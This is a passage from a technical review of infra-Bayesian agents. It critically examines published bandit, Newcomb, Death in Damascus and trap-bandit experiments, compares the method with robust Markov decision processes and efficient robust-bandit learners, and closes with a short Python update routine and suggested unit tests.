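        value(π) = min over (λμ, b) in belief(π) of λ·E_μ[f] + b
    pick the π with the highest value
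    draw an action from π; give π and the action to the environment
    observe the result, which defines the event L
    for each (λμ, b) in belief:
        replace it with (λμ·L, b + λ·E_μ[(1 − L)·f])
    renormalise, so that reward 0 is worth 0 and reward 1 is worth 1
```

The environment receives the whole policy so that a simulated predictor can read it. The predictor sees the agent's probabilities but not the result of the agent's random draw. The 2020 theory excluded this kind of private randomness.

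The update uses *f* as the off-event value *g*. This keeps the agent consistent only if the expectation over the missed branches is computed with the actions the agent would have taken there. The loop chooses the policy again each round, so code for longer problems would also have to record what the agent had planned for the branches it missed. In the coin game, a wrong record led to the worst of the four policies.

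A measure over infinite histories needs a compact form. For an arm that pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, the order of the results doesn't matter, so the program stores only the number of pulls *N* and the number of rewards *R*. If the agent gives weight *c*ᵢ to the reward probability *p*ᵢ, the recorded sequence has probability

Σ *c*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ^*R* · (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*N* − *R*)

For example, 7 rewards in 10 pulls are about 30 times as likely with a reward probability of 0.7 as with one of 0.3. After seeing this record, an agent that began with equal weights on the two values gives 0.7 a weight of about 0.97.

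### A belief with one a-measure

Aryal and colleagues first checked that the program reproduces ordinary Bayesian behaviour. They gave a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same finite grid of reward probabilities with a uniform prior, and ran both on four two-armed bandits. The infra-Bayesian agent held the whole grid in a single a-measure. With the same random seeds, the two agents had identical regret curves and choice probabilities.

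This confirms that the program handles likelihoods and predictions correctly, but it doesn't check the offset. With only one a-measure, the offset adds the same amount to the value of every option, and renormalising removes it, so a program that calculated the offset wrongly or left it out would still pass.

### Arms known only to within an interval

The next test has two arms whose reward probabilities can change every round. The agent knows only that the first arm's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm because it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round, compared with 0.3 for the first.

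For comparison, Aryal and colleagues used Bayesian agents that were each certain of one corner of the allowed region. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls the first arm. If the probabilities are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest loss is 0.3 per round, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

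These Bayesian agents are easy to beat. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also pull the second arm, since it expects 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. They argue that the intervals alone don't determine a prior, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent can use the intervals directly.

Regret is also an odd measure here, because the agent maximises its guaranteed reward instead of minimising its worst regret. A policy that pulled the second arm with probability 5/8 would have an average regret of at most 0.1875 per round, if the environment sets the probabilities before the agent draws its arm. The infra-Bayesian agent rejects that policy because its guaranteed reward is only 0.3625.

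The agent never switches, even if the first arm keeps giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues go too far in calling this correct on the grounds that an adversary might make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward. Under the same proviso about timing, an adversarial bandit algorithm of the kind described earlier earns nearly as much as the better arm whatever the environment does. Suppose the first arm gives 0.7 and the second 0.4 in each of 10,000 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent earns about 4,000, while the bandit algorithm earns 7,000 minus some multiple of 141. In the worst case, the algorithm falls short of the guaranteed 4,000 by only a similar multiple of 141.

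This test doesn't exercise the offset either. The probabilities can change freely from round to round, so the belief set is rectangular, and an agent that updated each distribution separately would also pull the second arm every time.

### Learners that value actions instead of policies

The third test uses Newcomb's problem, which many ordinary reinforcement learners fail. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in problems where the rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

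In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with the same probability. One-boxing earns 10 if the predictor predicted it and 0 otherwise. Two-boxing earns 5 more in either case.

Suppose a learner almost always takes one box and earns about 10. When it tries two-boxing, it earns about 15, because the predictor still expects one-boxing. Its estimated reward for two-boxing rises above its estimate for one-boxing, so it switches. The predictor then starts to expect two-boxing, and the learner's reward falls to about 5. If it tries one-boxing again, it finds the box empty, so it has no reason to switch back.

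Bell and colleagues explain this with the idea of a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action the agent takes under it is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes only the actions with the highest estimates, any policy it settles on is ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box. A learner that stops exploring may keep one-boxing, but only because it never finds out what two-boxing would earn.

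Some learners never converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the same one. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for rare random trials never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even learners that mix their actions more smoothly fail to converge.

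These failures depend on what the predictor reads. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary decision process if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. With a perfect forecast, a learner gets 10 every time it takes one box and 5 every time it takes both, so it learns to take one.

### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

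Aryal and colleagues' version has the same payoffs of 1 and 10 as the example used to explain Nirvana, but its predictor can be wrong. The agent one-boxes with probability *p*. A predictor of accuracy α reads *p* and predicts one-boxing with probability

*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

If α is 1, this equals *p*. If α is 0.5, the predictor is guessing. The agent receives 10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, and 1 more whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

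*V*(*p*) = 10 · [*p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10α + *p*(20α − 11)

The coefficient of *p* is positive when α is above 11/20, or 0.55. Above that accuracy the agent should always one-box, which earns 10α, and below it the agent should always two-box, which earns 11 − 10α. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. The threshold depends on the ratio of the amounts in the two boxes. With the traditional $1,000 and $1,000,000 it would be 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than chance would justify one-boxing.

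The simulated agent chose the best policy at the accuracies tested and earned that policy's reward, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

The test involves no learning. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and its belief doesn't change with what it observes. Each candidate policy therefore has one known expected value, so the agent has no worst case to consider. The program also doesn't need Nirvana, because the belief directly describes how the prediction depends on the policy.

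The agent succeeds where value-based learners fail because it scores whole policies instead of actions. Learners outside infra-Bayesianism can do this too. According to Bell and colleagues, most earlier work on learning in such problems had the learner assign values directly to policies, and those learners converge to the policy with the highest expected utility among those they consider.

Aryal and colleagues claim in the abstract that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents" in this problem. It does outperform a causal agent, but they acknowledge that an evidential agent also takes one box. They say the evidential agent does so for the wrong reason and can misbehave in similar problems. Counterfactual mugging would have been a better test of the difference, because there the infra-Bayesian agent pays only if its program calculates the offsets correctly.

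### The trap bandit

The last experiment combines learning with Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. A Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if it were true. Regret is the expected reward lost relative to an agent that knows the true world.

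| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
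| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 0.01 chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. The trap's average reward is then 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of the trap, and 960 to pulling it every time. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret.

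An agent that gives the risky world a probability of *w* expects the better-paying arm to earn about 0.7 − 10*w*, which is less than 0.3 when *w* is above 0.04. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 therefore keeps pulling that arm until a catastrophe proves the world is risky. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, close to the rates of 0.65 and 0.645 in the table.

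By the same calculation, a greedy Bayesian needs only a prior somewhat above 0.04 to avoid the trap. The experiment tests only priors of 0.99 and 0.01. A prior of one half, the obvious choice for someone who knows nothing about the two worlds, should make the greedy Bayesian behave much like the infra-Bayesian agent.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* compares infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents in mostly risky and mostly safe worlds. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior matches it on every figure in the table. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. It pulls the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds because it uses what it learns about the arms to avoid the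 better one. The paper's title is fair only as a claim about the worse of the two settings. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is never above 39.6, while that of a greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 can reach 609.6.

Even that advantage depends on the length of the run. An agent could instead pull the better-paying arm until a catastrophe occurs and then switch for good. In a risky world, it would pull that arm about 100 times on average and lose about 960, however long the run is. In a safe world, it would lose almost nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent loses 0.4 on every pull in a safe world, so its total loss exceeds 960 after 2,400 pulls. In longer runs, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore has the higher worst-case regret.

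Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret remains linear, growing in proportion to the number of rounds. This is consistent with the theory's regret bounds, which compare the agent's reward with the best guarantee under the true hypothesis. By that measure, an agent that earns 0.3 per pull in a safe world has no regret, because a hypothesis covering both worlds guarantees only 0.3. The linear regret comes from putting the two worlds into one hypothesis. Each world is an ordinary distribution with known parameters, so the designers could equally have made them two hypotheses with prior weights, which would have made the agent Bayesian.

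The trap bandit is the only one of the four experiments that combines several a-measures with informative observations, so the offsets might have mattered there. But they don't affect the agent's choices in that experiment either. A single catastrophe loses more reward than 100 pulls can earn, so the risky world is worse under every policy and after every observation that leaves it unclear which world the agent is in. The agent therefore has no need to hedge between the worlds, and one that updated each world separately would pull the same arms. The published results show that the program runs and that maximin produces caution, but they don't test the feature that distinguishes the infra-Bayesian update from older rules.

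### Robust Markov decision processes

The nearest established method is the robust Markov decision process, which operations researchers have studied since the mid-2000s. In Gelb's tiger model, for example, the agent plans for the least favourable transition probabilities in a set.

The problem's difficulty depends on the set. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) summarises the main results. For general sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. The best policies may also have to randomise and remember the past. If the rectangularity condition holds for each state and action, meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for each, there is always a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

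An example adapted from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows a drawback of the condition. From a starting state, the agent has two actions. One leads to a good state with probability *p*, and the other with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise the agent reaches a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start.

Suppose *p* is either 0 or 1 and never changes. An agent can try one action, see where it leads, and know which action to take from then on, so it misses the good state at most once. In a rectangular set, the outcomes of the two actions vary independently, so both actions can lead to the bad state. Every policy then guarantees only 0, and the agent has no reason to learn.

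Separate updating is safe for rectangular sets, so an agent that uses them doesn't need offsets. The infra-Bayesian update could be useful for other sets, but for those the computation is hard in general. Storing only corners doesn't remove the difficulty, because the starting belief may already have too many, even though the update adds none. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose moves have unknown probabilities. The program has to evaluate 4 extreme cases with two independent unknowns and 16 with four, and it would have to evaluate more than a million with twenty.

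Aryal and colleagues discuss robust decision processes as related work, but the agents they ran for comparison are all Bayesian. A robust agent would have chosen the second arm in the interval test and avoided the trap in the trap bandit. An experiment with several states and a set that isn't rectangular would be more informative. Aryal and colleagues say work on multi-step problems is under way.

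### Learning efficiently

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments. The closest later work is theoretical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies when an agent can learn the imprecise bandits of Kosoy's thesis, now called robust bandits, in a reasonable amount of computing time.

In the solved case, each arm is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. An adversary may choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies the true equations, and the agent doesn't know which equations are true.

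A simple version of the learner plays one arm for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that it currently treats as possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid whenever a block's average falls outside. For the next block, it picks the arm with the best worst-case reward within the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the learner tries that arm to find out more about it.

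Longer blocks give more accurate averages but commit the agent to each arm for longer. With blocks of *n* rounds, the regret over *T* rounds is at most of order *n* + *T*/√*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. The best choice is *n* = *T*^(2/3), which gives blocks of 10,000 rounds in a run of a million. A refined version reduces the regret to order √*T*, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

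The simple learner has no prior or offsets. It gets sublinear regret by learning which hypothesis is true, without updating an infradistribution. This fits Kosoy's earlier remark that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than the update rule. It also suggests that an efficient infra-Bayesian agent might look quite different from Aryal and colleagues' program.

### Checks for a new implementation

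For a belief that doesn't depend on the policy, the update takes a few lines of Python. Here a belief is a list of a-measures, each made up of a list of weights and an offset.

```
def update(belief, L, g):
    raw = []
    for m, b in belief:
        kept = [w * l for w, l in zip(m, L)]
        missed = sum(w * (1 - l) * x for w, l, x in zip(m, L, g))
        raw.append((kept, b + missed))
    c = min(b for m, b in raw)
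    P = min(sum(m) + b for m, b in raw) - c
    return [([w / P for w in m], (b - c) / P) for m, b in raw]
```

A full program should also rescale all rewards to between 0 and 1 before updating, use the same *c* and *P* for every policy, and stop with a warning if *P* is zero.

The program should reproduce Bayes' rule when the belief has a single a-measure, whatever the off-event value.

When a belief contains several a-measures, a program can test the identity *h*(*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*) = *c* + *P* · *h*′(*f*) on thousands of random beliefs, events and rewards. This test catches arithmetic mistakes, but not a wrong off-event value that both sides of the equation use. A second test can catch that error by calculating the best full plan from the original belief in a small problem and checking that the updated agent follows it.

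Ellsberg's urn with red, black and yellow balls makes a good unit test. The starting belief has weights (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3, 0) on the three colours, with no offsets, and the event is "not yellow". The most useful case puts a reward of 0.3 on yellow. The program should then return 0.625 for the red ticket and 0.375 for the black one. This case catches programs that fail to add the offset or that normalise each a-measure separately.

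Any larger experiment should include an agent that updates each distribution separately but is otherwise identical to the infra-Bayesian agent. If the two agents always make the same choices, the experiment doesn't test the update. Their choices differ in the variant of the coin game with the reward of 0.1, where the infra-Bayesian agent should always say "tails" and the other agent should match the coin.
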